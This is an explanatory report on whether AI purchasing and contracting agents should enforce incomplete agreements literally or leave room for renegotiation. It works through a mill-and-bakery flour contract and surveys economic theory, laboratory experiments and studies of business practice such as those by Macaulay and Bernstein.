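# Should AI agents enforce incomplete agreements literally or leave room for renegotiation and good faith?

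## What is an incomplete agreement, and what choices does it leave an agent?

An incomplete agreement is one whose terms either do not settle what each side must do in some possible event or settle it in a way that does not make sense. Nearly every real contract is incomplete. A forty-page shop lease may not cover who bears the loss if the city closes the street for a year. When such an event happens, the parties can hold each other to the words, change them, break the deal and pay damages, or make some allowance and carry on. Lawyers, economists and business people have long argued about that choice, and it now arises for AI systems too, because firms have begun to let them make and manage agreements on their behalf.

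The principal is the person or firm whose money is at stake. An AI agent negotiates, accepts or performs agreements for the principal, using a language model, the technology behind chatbots. The counterparty is the other side of the agreement and may have its own AI agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economic survey of such agents, that no principal can specify every case an agent might meet. So both the agreement between the two sides and each agent's instructions can have gaps.

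Firms have moved faster than consumers in letting AI agents buy for them. Agents made fewer than 1% of US purchases over Black Friday and Cyber Monday in 2026, according to an Accenture executive quoted in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and only 9% of the 25,590 consumers in an Accenture survey that January were open to fully autonomous shopping. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that agents already negotiate supplier contracts. Amazon's marketplace for business software lets a company give an agent a budget and rules about which purchases need a person's approval, according to *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously* (Shao, 2026). Vladimir Keil, whose company Lio sells purchasing agents, said in an October interview that customers begin by approving every move and later let the agents bargain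 alone over purchases worth tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to 鲍's summary in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. For supply contracts worth hundreds of millions, Lio keeps human engineers involved. The law is less settled than the technology. *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, an April 2026 article from the American Arbitration Association (AAA-ICDR), treats as an open question what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to, or on whose authority.

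### The flour contract

In this report's running example, a mill's agent agrees to supply a bakery's agent with flour for a year at $1.00 per kg. The flour costs the mill $0.80 per kg to produce and is worth $1.30 per kg to the bakery, which would rather go without than pay more. Partway through the year, a country that grows much of the mill's wheat bans exports. The contract does not cover export bans. In one version, the ban raises the mill's cost to $1.20 per kg, and in the other, to $1.50.

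| Per kg delivered at $1.00 | Before the ban | Cost rises to $1.20 | Cost rises to $1.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mill gains or loses | +$0.20 | −$0.20 | −$0.50 |
| Bakery gains | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 |
| Both together | +$0.50 | +$0.10 | −$0.20 |

The mill loses money in both versions, but they differ in the bottom row. When the flour costs $1.20 to make, it is worth more than that to the bakery ($1.30), so the trade still benefits the two firms taken together. When it costs $1.50, it costs more to make than it is worth, so the trade leaves them worse off overall.

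In one sense the contract is complete, because even under the ban the mill owes flour at $1.00, whatever wheat costs. The bakery may have agreed to a fixed price for a year to protect itself against a bad harvest or a trade war, and the mill may have charged for that protection. But it is also possible that neither side considered export bans, and that neither would have chosen to keep the mill grinding at $1.50. The contract would have the same wording in both cases. Much of the disagreement about literal enforcement, which means insisting on the written terms whatever has happened since, is about which of these explanations fits a given contract.

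### Why the text has no clause for the ban

The usual explanation for incomplete agreements is cost. People cannot foresee everything, and even for events they do foresee, someone has to write the clause and get the other side to accept it. Suppose the bakery takes 100,000 kg a year and there is a 1% chance of a ban that pushes the cost to $1.50. Delivering all that flour after a ban would waste $20,000, so a clause that prevented the waste would be worth at most $200 in advance, which would pay for very little of a lawyer's time.

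Language models can draft a clause for pennies, but early evidence suggests that the contracts they negotiate can still leave out useful terms. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had pairs of language models negotiate a catering supply contract and then perform it through weeks of random prices, spoilage and lost deliveries. Unless prompted, the models failed to add contingency clauses, which fix what follows if a stated event occurs, even where such clauses could have improved the contract. When conditions were highly uncertain, the models often agreed to terms they could not satisfy.

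The cost of drafting terms doesn't fully explain why agreements are incomplete. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart observe in *More Is Less* that people routinely leave out events that are easy to foresee and describe. Many contracts set a price for performance but have no term for breach. Few contracts in 2020 had a pandemic clause, and the two economists knew of no evidence that firms had rushed to add one afterwards. Part of the reason may be that proposing a clause can reveal what a party knows. If the mill's agent suggests an export-ban clause, the bakery's agent may wonder what the mill has heard.

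Another reason, from Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart, is that a clause written for one event can cause a dispute when a different one occurs. If the flour contract did raise the price to $1.15 after a domestic drought, the mill might argue that the export ban is just like a drought, the bakery might argue that it isn't, and whoever lost would perform grudgingly. Without the drought clause, the two might have settled quickly. This result comes from a theoretical model and is strongest where the parties already share a view of a fair split, but it suggests that a longer contract isn't always better.

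Some facts also cannot be verified in court. The mill knows whether the ban has raised its cost to $1.20 or to $1.50, but the bakery only suspects, and a judge would have to reconstruct the figure from the evidence of rival accountants. In *Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design*, Choi and Triantis (2010) describe the general problem, in which each party knows things that the other does not and the court knows less than either. The parties could instead tie the flour price to a published wheat index, which anyone can check, but an index tracks one mill's cost only loosely. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, notes that parties often respond by writing a simple contract and counting on renegotiation once they know what has happened, with reputation and repeat business to keep both sides reasonable.

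Finally, some terms are vague on purpose. A promise of "best efforts" is quick to write but expensive to litigate, whereas a precise delivery schedule takes longer to write but is cheaper to litigate. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, treat the choice between them as a way of dividing costs between drafting and litigation. Choi and Triantis argue that the expense of a lawsuit can itself be useful. Their example is the clause that lets a buyer walk away from a corporate takeover after a "material adverse change" in the target company. A numerical trigger, such as a fall in revenue, would be easy to write, yet sophisticated parties keep the vague wording. Because suing over vague words is expensive, a seller who knows that its company has deteriorated will tend not to sue, while a seller with a good case will. The argument holds only when the cost of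 suing falls within a certain range relative to the sum at stake, but that range is fairly broad.

### Four responses

The ban has happened and the mill's agent has seen the new wheat prices. What can each side do?

The bakery's agent can enforce the contract literally and demand the flour at $1.00. The mill's agent can also be literal, delivering exactly what the contract requires and holding the bakery to every payment date.

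Either agent can propose to renegotiate, which means changing the terms by mutual consent. The mill's agent might ask for a higher price, smaller deliveries, or release from the contract in return for a payment. The bakery's agent can refuse, and then the old terms stand.

The mill's agent can also stop delivering without the bakery's consent and pay for the bakery's loss, which on these figures is $0.30 per kg. The bakery's agent has the same option, though a rise in the mill's costs gives the bakery no reason to leave the agreement.

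The agents can instead leave the terms unchanged and adjust in good faith, which means performing honestly and not defeating what the other side could reasonably expect from the deal. The bakery's agent might accept half-loads for a month without claiming compensation. The mill's agent might give warning on the day of the ban and keep delivering at a loss for a few weeks while the bakery looks for another supplier.

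Renegotiation changes a contract's terms, unlike interpretation and waiver, which are easily confused with it. Interpreting a contract means working out what its words already require. If the flour contract excused the mill for "events beyond its control", the agents could disagree about whether that covers a ban that makes wheat expensive but not unobtainable. Settling that dispute would not change the contract. A waiver is one side's choice not to use a right it has. When the bakery's agent lets a late delivery pass, the delivery date is still in the contract.

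The difference has legal consequences. Flour counts as goods, so its sale in New York falls under the state's version of the Uniform Commercial Code. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* (2025) contains the relevant rules. An agreed change binds both sides even if only one of them gave something up for it. The bakery can withdraw a waiver for future deliveries with reasonable notice, unless the mill has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unjust. An attempted change that lacks the signed record required by the contract can still operate as a waiver. So if the bakery's agent writes that late deliveries are fine for now, it may have given up the bakery's right to prompt deliveries until the bakery gives reasonable notice, even if no one there intended that.

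### Requests that avoid waste and requests that move money

Suppose the mill's agent asks to renegotiate when flour costs $1.50 a kilogram to make. Both firms can gain from cancelling the delivery, because the flour costs more to make than it is worth to the bakery. The mill saves $0.50 on every kilogram it doesn't deliver and the bakery gives up $0.30, so both are better off if the mill pays the bakery an amount between those two figures for each kilogram.

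The case is different at $1.20. If the mill's agent asks for a price of $1.20 and gets it, the mill gains $0.20 per kg and the bakery loses $0.20, while the flour and bread they make stay the same. The exception is when the mill would go bankrupt at $1.00. A higher price then preserves a trade that is still worth $0.10 per kg to the two of them together, so the bakery might sensibly agree to it.

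However, the bakery's agent receives much the same message each time. A mill with costs of $1.20 has an incentive to claim they are $1.50, or to hint at bankruptcy. It might even ask for more when its costs haven't risen, because the bakery has set up its production line around this flour and cannot easily switch (economists call this hold-up). Outside data helps somewhat. In Keil's example, a supplier wants 10% more because oil has gone up by 10%. Lio's software shows the buyer that oil-based material makes up only 30% of the part, which by Keil's reckoning justifies a rise of about 4%. A bakery's agent could check wheat prices in the same way, but it could not see how much cheap wheat the mill had in its silos.

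### What changes when software makes the choice

A human buyer at the bakery would face the same four options and the same doubts about the mill's story, but would work under limits that software mostly lacks.

One limit on enforcement is the effort it takes. Companies miss discounts and service credits in their supplier contracts because nobody rereads them after signing. Docusign, the electronic-signature company, now sells AI that rereads the contracts and flags what the customer has missed, according to PYMNTS's *Docusign’s AI Reads Signed Contracts to Find Missed Savings* (2026). It also plans to flag purchases that fall outside contract terms, as Bishop reported in *A rare second exit* (2026) when the company bought a spending-analysis startup. An agent that recovers missed savings clearly serves its principal, but it may also disrupt contracts whose parties counted on enforcement being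 expensive. If Choi and Triantis are right that the cost of a lawsuit keeps weak claims out of court, agents that make claims nearly free to bring would lead to more weak claims.

Agents also make bargaining cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues expect them to negotiate terms, write contracts and monitor compliance at very low marginal cost. Keil says that before agents, a large company would often pay a $40,000 bill without haggling because it had nobody to spare. In the $1.50 version of the flour story, cheaper bargaining helps because the two agents could agree on a cancellation in minutes, but the mill's agent could also ask for a better price every Monday.

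The last difference is repetition, since many businesses may use the same model. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents running on the company's Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees for a week without checking back with the owners. In the run that counted, the agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Some owners had asked for hard bargaining and others for kindness, yet aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or, once the researchers accounted for asking prices, on what they fetched. The choice of model did affect prices. Across the experiment's parallel runs, the stronger of two models got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, where the median price was $12. These were one-off sales between colleagues, with no long contract to perform, so they are evidence about bargaining and not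 about enforcement. But if instructions have as little effect on how a model treats contract terms, the same tendency will appear in every deal it handles. A soft-hearted human buyer costs one bakery some money. If ten thousand bakeries use the same lenient model, a mill that finds wording that wins a concession from one can use it on all of them. If the model enforces terms strictly instead, every mill caught by the export ban will get the same demand for flour at $1.00 in the same week.

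## When does room to renegotiate help the parties, and when does it harm them?

Once the export ban has made flour cost more than it is worth, the freedom to change the contract can only help the mill and the bakery, as long as the old terms stand if either refuses a change. The drawback comes much earlier, around the time of signing, because firms spend money on a trading relationship before they know how it will turn out. How much they spend depends on what they expect to keep after any later bargaining.

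Suppose the mill could buy a $50,000 grinder to make an unusual flour that only this bakery wants. Economists call this a relationship-specific investment because it has value only within one trading relationship. Once the mill has paid for the grinder, the bakery can insist on a price that covers the wheat and labour but not the machine, and the mill will do better to accept than to leave the grinder idle. This is hold-up again, this time by the buyer. A mill that expects this won't buy the grinder, even if the new flour would have been worth far more than $50,000 to the bakery.

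Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) that when a contract has a gap, whoever owns the machines decides how to use them, and so bargains from a stronger position. Ownership should therefore go to the side whose investment matters more. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and John Moore modeled parties who settle the open points by bargaining once they know what has happened. Each then has to share the gains from its earlier investment with the other, so both invest too little.

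### One investment under four contracts

Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, had 960 people play a small game about this problem. Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, set out the game's solution before having language models play it. A seller has one unit to sell, and only one buyer wants it. Before the sale, the seller can adapt the unit to the buyer's needs, which costs €8 and raises its value to the buyer from €10 to €22. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted the unit, but no court can verify it, so the parties can't simply write a bonus for adapting into the contract.

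Economists solve such a game backward, finding the best final move and then working out what a player who foresees it will do earlier. They assume that both sides care only about their own money and will never meet again. The table shows what each side ends up with under four arrangements.

| | Seller / buyer if the seller adapts | Seller / buyer if it does not | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
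| No contract | −€8 / €22 | €0 / €10 | No adaptation |
| Fixed price of €15 | €7 / €7 | €15 / −€5 | Buyer refuses to sign |
| Option at €15, no renegotiation | €7 / €7 | €0 / €0 | Seller adapts |
| Option at €15, renegotiable | −€8 / €22 | €0 / €10 | No adaptation |

With no contract, the buyer makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer after seeing the unit. The seller gets nothing if it refuses and can't recover any money it has spent on adapting, so it will accept an offer at or near zero. Adapting would therefore cost the seller €8 and earn it little or nothing.

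A fixed price of €15 protects the seller too well, because the sale goes through whatever the seller does. The seller therefore does not spend the €8. The buyer foresees paying €15 for a unit worth €10 and refuses to sign.

An option lets the buyer choose whether to buy at €15 after seeing the unit. If the buyer declines, no later sale is possible. The buyer would gain €7 by buying an adapted unit and lose €5 by buying an unadapted one, so it buys only if the seller has adapted the unit. The seller therefore adapts it to make the sale.

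If the buyer can make its own offer after declining the option, it will turn down even the adapted unit at €15, offer zero, and get it. The seller expects this, so it doesn't adapt the unit, exactly as if there were no contract.

In this example, freedom to renegotiate costs the two sides €4 in total, and it can leave the buyer worse off too. At an option price of €15, the buyer would rather have no contract, because it would make €10 instead of €7. But at €11, the seller still adapts and makes €3, and the buyer makes €11, which is €1 more than it would make if it couldn't commit to not renegotiating.

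The prediction depends somewhat on who has more bargaining power in the final negotiation. If the two sides split the value of the unit equally, the seller would get €11 for an adapted unit and €5 for an unadapted one, and the extra €6 wouldn't cover the €8 cost of adapting. The seller gains from adapting only if it captures more than two-thirds of the added value. A seller who sets the price can do that, and will adapt without a contract. A renegotiable option would then make matters worse, as Yao and colleagues show, because the buyer could always buy the adapted unit for €15. That would leave the seller €7 after the cost of adapting, less than the nearly €10 it could have charged for an unadapted unit.

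This game leaves out the reason for wanting renegotiation, which is that something unexpected might happen. Suppose the buyer's plans may change after the seller has adapted the unit, leaving it worth only €5, adapted or not. Under the firm option at €15, there is then no sale, so the two sides lose that €5 as well as the €8 spent on adapting the unit. Under open terms, the seller never adapts the unit, but the two sides always trade. If the chance of a change is 10%, the firm option yields a combined average of €11.80, against €9.50 for open terms. If it is 30%, the firm option yields €7.40 and open terms €8.50. A buyer and seller who put the chance below the break-even point of just under 24% should want terms they cannot reopen.

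### Investments that survive renegotiation

Many investments don't need such protection. Nöldeke and Schmidt (1995) studied option contracts, and Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) studied ordinary remedies for breach. Both pairs found that a contract can protect an investment despite later renegotiation if the investment benefits the investor directly, because renegotiation starts from the old terms, which already reward the investor. If the €8 instead buys a machine that cuts the seller's own production cost by €12, and the buyer has agreed to pay €15, the seller can refuse a later request for a lower price, deliver under the old terms and keep the whole saving.

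Ordinary supply contracts don't reward an investment when the benefit goes to the other side. A seller who improves the unit for the buyer still gets €15, and has to hope for a share of the gain in later bargaining. Che and Hausch (1999) showed that for such investments, a contract open to renegotiation may do no better than no contract. So an ordinary supply contract protects a mill fairly well if it installs a cheaper oven for drying grain, but not if it spends months developing a blend that makes one particular bakery's bread rise better.

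### Could a cleverer contract do the job?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the foundations of this literature in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). The models assume that people can foresee their payoffs well enough to decide whether to invest. But people who can do that, Maskin and Tirole argued, don't need to describe future events in advance. They can agree to report the event after it has happened, under rules that give each side a reason to be honest. The court then only needs to see what each side reported, without having to find out whether it was true.

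Under one such scheme for the adapted unit, the buyer announces whether the seller adapted the unit, and pays €15 if it says yes and €5 if it says no. After a "no", the seller may challenge. The buyer then pays a €20 fine and may buy the unit for €16. If it buys, the unit must be worth more than €16 to it, so it was lying, and the seller collects the fine. If it declines, the seller also pays €20, and both fines go to charity. The buyer therefore tells the truth, because it would lose a challenge if it lied about an adapted unit, and the seller doesn't challenge an honest buyer, because it would lose its own €20. The seller earns €7 by adapting and €5 by not adapting, so it adapts.

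Hart and Moore replied in 1999, and Ilya Segal published a related argument the same year. Schemes like this one work only if both sides carry them through. Suppose the buyer has lied about an adapted unit and the seller has challenged. The buyer can decline to pay €16 and then offer €1 outside the contract. The seller will accept, since the unit is worthless to anyone else. Declining therefore no longer proves that the buyer was honest, no sensible seller will risk the fine, and the scheme fails for the same reason as the renegotiable option. Hart, Moore and Segal showed that when the possible trades are complex and the parties can't rule out renegotiation, leaving the terms for later may serve them as well as writing an elaborate contract.

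The effect of renegotiation also depends on its timing. Göller (2019) starts from Joel Watson's finding that such schemes can achieve the most when renegotiation is impossible, less when it comes before the announcements, and least when it comes after them. Göller shows that parties who renegotiate before the announcements can often still reach the best possible outcome. Most of the harm seems to come from renegotiating at the very end, as with the €1 offer.

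The disagreement depends on whether parties can commit themselves not to renegotiate. This is hard because two parties who agree never to change their contract can also agree to drop that promise, and by the time the buyer offers €1 they both want to. This difficulty is one attraction of writing agreements as code that nobody can alter. Firms don't usually sign contracts with fines payable to charity, which fits the reply better than the challenge, although lawyers' habits or unfamiliarity with such terms could also explain it.

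### What people did in the same game

The prediction for Hoppe and Schmitz's laboratory experiment was that sellers would adapt the unit only under the firm option. Yao and colleagues report that sellers adapted in 50 of 55 pairs (90.9%) with the firm option, but also in 22 of 53 (41.5%) with no contract, 15 of 64 (23.4%) with a fixed price, and 43 of 64 (67.2%) with the renegotiable option, which was predicted to be worthless.

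The firm option did best, as predicted, but the renegotiable option came out about halfway between the firm option and no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the written price of €15 may have changed what the two sides felt they were owed. A seller who thinks €15 is the proper price may turn down €1 out of resentment, and a buyer who expects that will offer more. A dislike of unequal payoffs alone wouldn't explain why the renegotiable option did better than no contract, because the buyer is equally free to set the price in both cases and only the written price differs.

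### Contracts as reference points

In the theory Hart and Moore published in 2008 as *Contracts as Reference Points*, people don't feel entitled to outcomes outside the contract they signed, but they tend to feel entitled to the best outcome within it. If the contract allows a range of prices, the seller hopes for the top and the buyer for the bottom, so at least one of them will be disappointed. A disappointed party follows the letter of the contract but not its spirit, which hurts the other side in ways no court would punish. Economists call this shading. A single fixed price avoids this disappointment, but it may prevent trade when costs change.

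Fehr, Hart and Zehnder (2011), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, tested the theory with students in Zurich, who played 15 rounds with changing partners. Each buyer wanted one unit, worth 140 points at normal quality and 100 at low quality. Normal quality cost the seller 20 points to produce 80% of the time, and 80 points otherwise. The buyer first chose between a fixed price and a price range. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set either the fixed price or the bottom of the range (the top was always 140). After both sides learned the seller's cost, a buyer who had chosen a range picked a price within it. The seller then chose the quality. Low quality cost 5 points more to produce, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it. When the cost was high, a fixed price could not cover it, so the two did not trade and each received 10 points.

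Buyers chose the fixed price half the time and on average did better with it, even though a buyer who expects sellers to care only about money should always choose the range. The range allows the same low price in good times and also permits trade in bad times.

| | Fixed price | Price range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price, low costs | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Normal quality, low costs | 94% | 75% |
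| Normal quality, high costs | No trade | 70% |
| Buyer's average earnings | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average earnings | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Buyers with a range paid about ten points more and still got low quality more often. But the two sides' combined earnings, the sum of the last two rows, were about 96 points under either contract. The fixed price avoided a lot of shading, but it also prevented all trade in the high-cost rounds and moved about nine points from the seller to the buyer. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge that the range would have outperformed the fixed price if shading had been less damaging or high-cost rounds more frequent.

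Two variations fit the theory well. In one, the researchers lowered the top of the price range from 140 to 95, the lowest price allowed when costs were high. High-cost sellers could then get only 95, slightly less than before, yet the share who delivered normal quality rose from 70% to 95%. In the other, a random draw replaced the auction. Prices came from the same distribution, but normal quality under fixed prices fell from 94% to 84%, apparently because sellers accepted a low price more readily when they had competed for it. Erlei and Reinhold (2012), in *To Choose or Not to Choose*, re-ran the original experiment and again found reference-point effects.

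None of these buyers could change a contract after signing it. A follow-up by Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (2015), let buyers do so without the seller's consent, which makes it a harsher test than renegotiation proper. Fixed prices still influenced behavior, even though buyers could change them at will. When costs were low, 91% of buyers with a fixed price left it alone, and only 6% of sellers delivered low quality, the same rate as when no revision was possible. When costs were high, 80% of these buyers raised the price so that trade could go ahead, and about 15% of the sellers who then traded delivered low quality. Buyers who fixed the price and revised it when necessary earned 85.4 points on average, compared with 80.8 for those who wrote flexibility into the contract from the start.

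A few buyers used their power to push the price below what the auction had set, and about half of their sellers responded with low quality. This was a bad bet because the buyer risked losing 40 points of value to save only a few. The rules didn't allow a price below 35, and the average fixed price was already about 38. That floor limits what we can learn about hold-up from the experiment, since buyers had little to gain, and sellers also had no sunk investment to lose. In the game with the adapted unit, a buyer can gain €15 by ignoring the option price, so the restraint of the Zurich students is weak evidence about how buyers would behave there.

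### How an extra clause can spoil later bargaining

People may also argue from the prices a contract sets for particular events. As the first section explained, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart think this is one reason for leaving foreseeable events out. To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose the flour contract obliges the mill to make an extra delivery in any public-holiday week for $110. In some of those weeks the delivery costs the mill $60 and is worth $100 to the bakery. In others it costs $120 and is worth $160. A court can check whether a week had a public holiday but can't tell which of the two kinds it was.

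Then a rival bakery closes in an ordinary week, and our bakery needs an extra delivery that will cost the mill $200 and is worth $300. The contract doesn't cover this. Without the holiday clause, two firms that consider an equal split fair would settle on $250. With the clause, both compare the delivery to the holiday weeks. The gain from trade is now $60 bigger than it was then, and both firms think the mill should get half of the increase, $30, on top of what it made then. But they remember different weeks. The mill remembers the cheap ones, when it made $50, so it feels entitled to an $80 profit and a price of $280. The bakery remembers the expensive ones, when the mill lost $10, so it arrives at a $20 profit for the mill and a price of $220.

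The harm from the clause depends on how vague the event is. If every holiday week were alike and the price divided the gain evenly, the clause would do no harm in this example. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart also find that firms with sharply opposed ideas of fairness should still write the clause, because their later bargaining will go badly with or without it, and the clause at least settles the holiday weeks. An extra clause can do the most harm to firms that already agree about what is fair, which is one argument for writing shared guiding principles into a contract instead of more contingencies.

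### When to fix the terms and when to leave them open

Under the theory, how firm the flour contract should be depends mainly on what the mill and the bakery must each spend before the first delivery. If the mill must develop a special blend that benefits only this bakery, the bakery should want to give up its power to reopen the price, since otherwise the mill may not develop the blend. The case for firmness is stronger if several mills bid for the work, because the winner is then more likely to accept the price as fair. The case weakens as large shocks become more likely, and it largely disappears if the mill's spending mostly lowers its own costs or if the mill could sell the same flour to anyone.

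The 2015 experiment suggests a compromise in which the parties fix one price and change it only when the trade would otherwise fail. The mill and the bakery would revise their contract if flour cost $1.50 to make, but not if it cost $1.20. The students could do this because buyer and seller both saw the seller's cost on their screens, whereas the bakery has to rely largely on the mill's word.

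## Why do people so often leave agreed terms unenforced?

Firms that have traded with each other for years often take each other's word and overlook many breaches that their contracts entitle them to punish. The best-known evidence comes from Macaulay's *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), which draws on interviews with 68 business people and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Under contract law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller its expenses so far plus its lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel orders freely, paying only for major expenses such as scrapped steel, and all 17 sales staff said they often had to accept this. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they saw nothing wrong with it.

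Even firms with a detailed contract would often settle a late delivery by telephone, as if the contract did not exist. None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers whom Macaulay asked about lawsuits had been in a contract case that went through trial. Some firms often had no binding contract to enforce. One manufacturer printed packaging with each customer's design, which made the packaging worthless to anyone else. When it checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956, it found that in 60% to 75% of them the two sides had not agreed on terms or had not formed a binding contract, although in theory a firm should want settled terms before making such a relationship-specific investment.

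Macaulay's explanation is that businesses kept their agreements mostly because of pressures other than the law. Sellers hoped for repeat orders, and a salesman who had dealt with the same purchasing agent for up to 25 years did not want to face him after a botched delivery. Purchasing agents also gossiped about bad suppliers. Legal threats soured relationships, and some business people feared that a carefully planned contract would lead the other side to do only what it required.

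Macaulay called his study preliminary and warned that the sample might be biased. It included no food producers, so no mills or bakeries. Contracts still mattered in his account. A party's legal position affected the bargaining even when nobody mentioned it, and buyers whom a default could ruin had reason to want careful, enforceable terms. Decades later, Bozovic and Hadfield interviewed another small sample of firms and also found that they enforced agreements informally. But these firms tailored their contracts, consulted them when problems arose, got legal advice on them and often amended them.

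### Norms for a relationship and norms for its end

Grain traders are an unusually good test of whether merchants want others to enforce their informal habits, because the US National Grain and Feed Association has used arbitrators who know the trade to settle its members' disputes since 1896. Bernstein's *Merchant law in a merchant court* (1996) found that even these arbitrators refused to let trade customs or the parties' past conduct override written terms. Ordinary American courts applying the Uniform Commercial Code often allow customs and past conduct to do so.

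Bernstein argues that merchants leave terms unenforced because they follow two sets of norms. While both sides want to keep trading, they follow relationship-preserving norms, such as overlooking a late truck or splitting an unexpected cost. End-game norms are the ones they would want a third party to apply once the relationship has broken down, and these usually match the written terms. A court that sees a year of tolerated late deliveries and concludes that the contract permits them is applying a relationship-preserving norm after the relationship has broken down.

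Bernstein was writing about courts, but an AI agent could easily make the reverse mistake and apply the norms for the end of a relationship to one that both firms want to continue. If the bakery's agent claims compensation for a truck that arrives two hours late in the middle of a good year, the claim may be valid, but the mill may take it as a sign that the bakery is leaving. A court or arbitrator who rules while the parties still hope to trade runs the same risk. Some cotton arbitrators seem to have understood this, and would decide who was liable but leave the two firms to agree on the damages.

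*Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (Bernstein, 2001) describes how textile mills and cotton merchants forgive each other. Weather, storage and transport cause so many problems that a mill often can't tell whether a merchant has cheated or been unlucky. Punishing every bad delivery would wreck good relationships, so mills and merchants tend to make allowances several times and respond only to a pattern of problems or a really bad breach. One mill executive described informal understandings about late deliveries and payments, but would invoke the written rules at once against a merchant with "bad intentions".

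Strict tribunals make this leniency safer, so enforcing terms literally when a relationship ends can encourage the parties to be flexible before then. A cotton merchant who accepts late payment five times doesn't lose the right to prompt payment the sixth time, because the industry's arbitrators won't treat past leniency as a change to the contract. Benesch's *Course of Performance as Contract Amendment or Waiver* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns that an ordinary court might treat it as a waiver.

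Some scholars do not accept that courts should follow the grain and cotton arbitrators. According to Gillette (2004), defenders of the Code reply that Bernstein has at most identified some conditions in which relying on custom works badly. Charny (1996), in *Illusions of a Spontaneous Order*, doubts that a trade association's rules are efficient just because the association adopted them, since a well-organized group of members may write rules that favor itself. Epstein, in *Facilitating incomplete contracts*, wants courts to consider how the parties' intentions developed after signing, at least where they deliberately left the contract loose. These objections are mostly about how courts should decide disputes, and they do little to challenge Bernstein's description of daily practice.

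It is hard for an agent to tell whether the parties still expect to deal with each other. Of the cases that one cotton tribunal heard between 1975 and 1996, 54% clearly involved parties who did not intend to deal with each other again. The relationship had usually ended because of insolvency or financial distress, the closing of an office, a change of control, or the retirement of someone directly involved. An agent that has only the contract and the delivery records would miss most of these events.

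### How much future cooperation needs

Economists use the term "relational contract" for an agreement that the parties keep mainly for the sake of their future dealings. Such an agreement holds only if those dealings are worth more to each party than what it could gain now by sacrificing them. Suppose flour prices have fallen, and the bakery could save $30,000 by rejecting a sound shipment over a mislabeled sack and buying elsewhere. The mill would then stop doing favors, such as rush deliveries, that are worth $5,000 a quarter to the bakery.

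Call the one-off gain from exploitation g, the value of the relationship per period s, and the weight on the next period d, where d is between 0 and 1. Exploiting the mill costs the bakery s × d next quarter, s × d² the quarter after that, and so on forever. Those losses add up to s × d/(1 − d), so the bakery does better to cooperate as long as

g ≤ s × d/(1 − d).

With g = 30 and s = 5, in thousands of dollars, d/(1 − d) must be at least 6, so d must be at least 6/7, or about 0.86.

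The weight d reflects both patience and the chance that the two firms will still be trading. If the bakery discounts money by 2% a quarter and there is a 5% chance each quarter that the relationship will end anyway, d is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.93, and the bakery should accept the shipment. If that chance rises to 15%, d falls to about 0.83 and the bakery should reject it. When both sides know which quarter will be the last, this calculation gives them no reason to behave well in that quarter and less reason to do so in the one before.

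The condition must also hold for the mill, using the mill's own figures. It assumes that the victim notices the exploitation and never cooperates again, but real punishments are often milder. Some of the mills Bernstein studied said they would deal with a merchant again a season or two after an arbitration. This leniency weakens the deterrent, although gossip strengthens it by putting the merchant's dealings with other mills at risk too.

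Cotton traders also deliberately give each other more to lose. Instead of signing one long contract, a mill and a merchant usually sign several with overlapping delivery dates, so that each side always has other deals to lose by misbehaving in one. A large enough shock can still overwhelm this arrangement. Another 18% of the tribunal's cases arose from a government subsidy program that made large sums depend on who held the cotton on a particular day. In the formula, g jumped while s and d stayed the same. An export ban could do the same to the flour contract, so an agent can infer only so much from past cooperation about how the counterparty will behave in a crisis.

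### Strict terms and forgiving staff

Most shoppers have little to lose by mistreating a store, whereas the store has a reputation to protect. Bebchuk and Posner (2006), in *One-Sided Contracts in Competitive Consumer Markets*, use this difference to explain why firms write harsh terms that they don't always apply. Suppose a clothing store wants to refund honest customers but not those who return a dress after wearing it to a wedding. A clerk can often tell the difference, but the store would struggle to prove it in court. If the store promises refunds for all unworn clothes, customers who wore the clothes will insist on refunds too. If it requires a receipt and lets clerks make exceptions, it can turn those customers away, and concern for its reputation gives it a reason to treat everyone else well.

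Johnston (2006) pointed to similar bargaining around standard terms in hospital bills, credit cards, home loans, rent-to-own stores and retail returns. More systematic evidence on retail has since come from *Consumer Contracts in Action* (Furth-Matzkin, 2021), which reports that many stores accepted returns that their written policies allowed them to refuse, some only after the customer complained.

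In line with Bebchuk and Posner, this result may mean that discretion screens out opportunists and keeps prices low for everyone else. But discretion may also favor people who complain. Customers who read and believe the policy will not ask for an exception, and Furth-Matzkin cites research suggesting that poorer and minority customers typically complain less.

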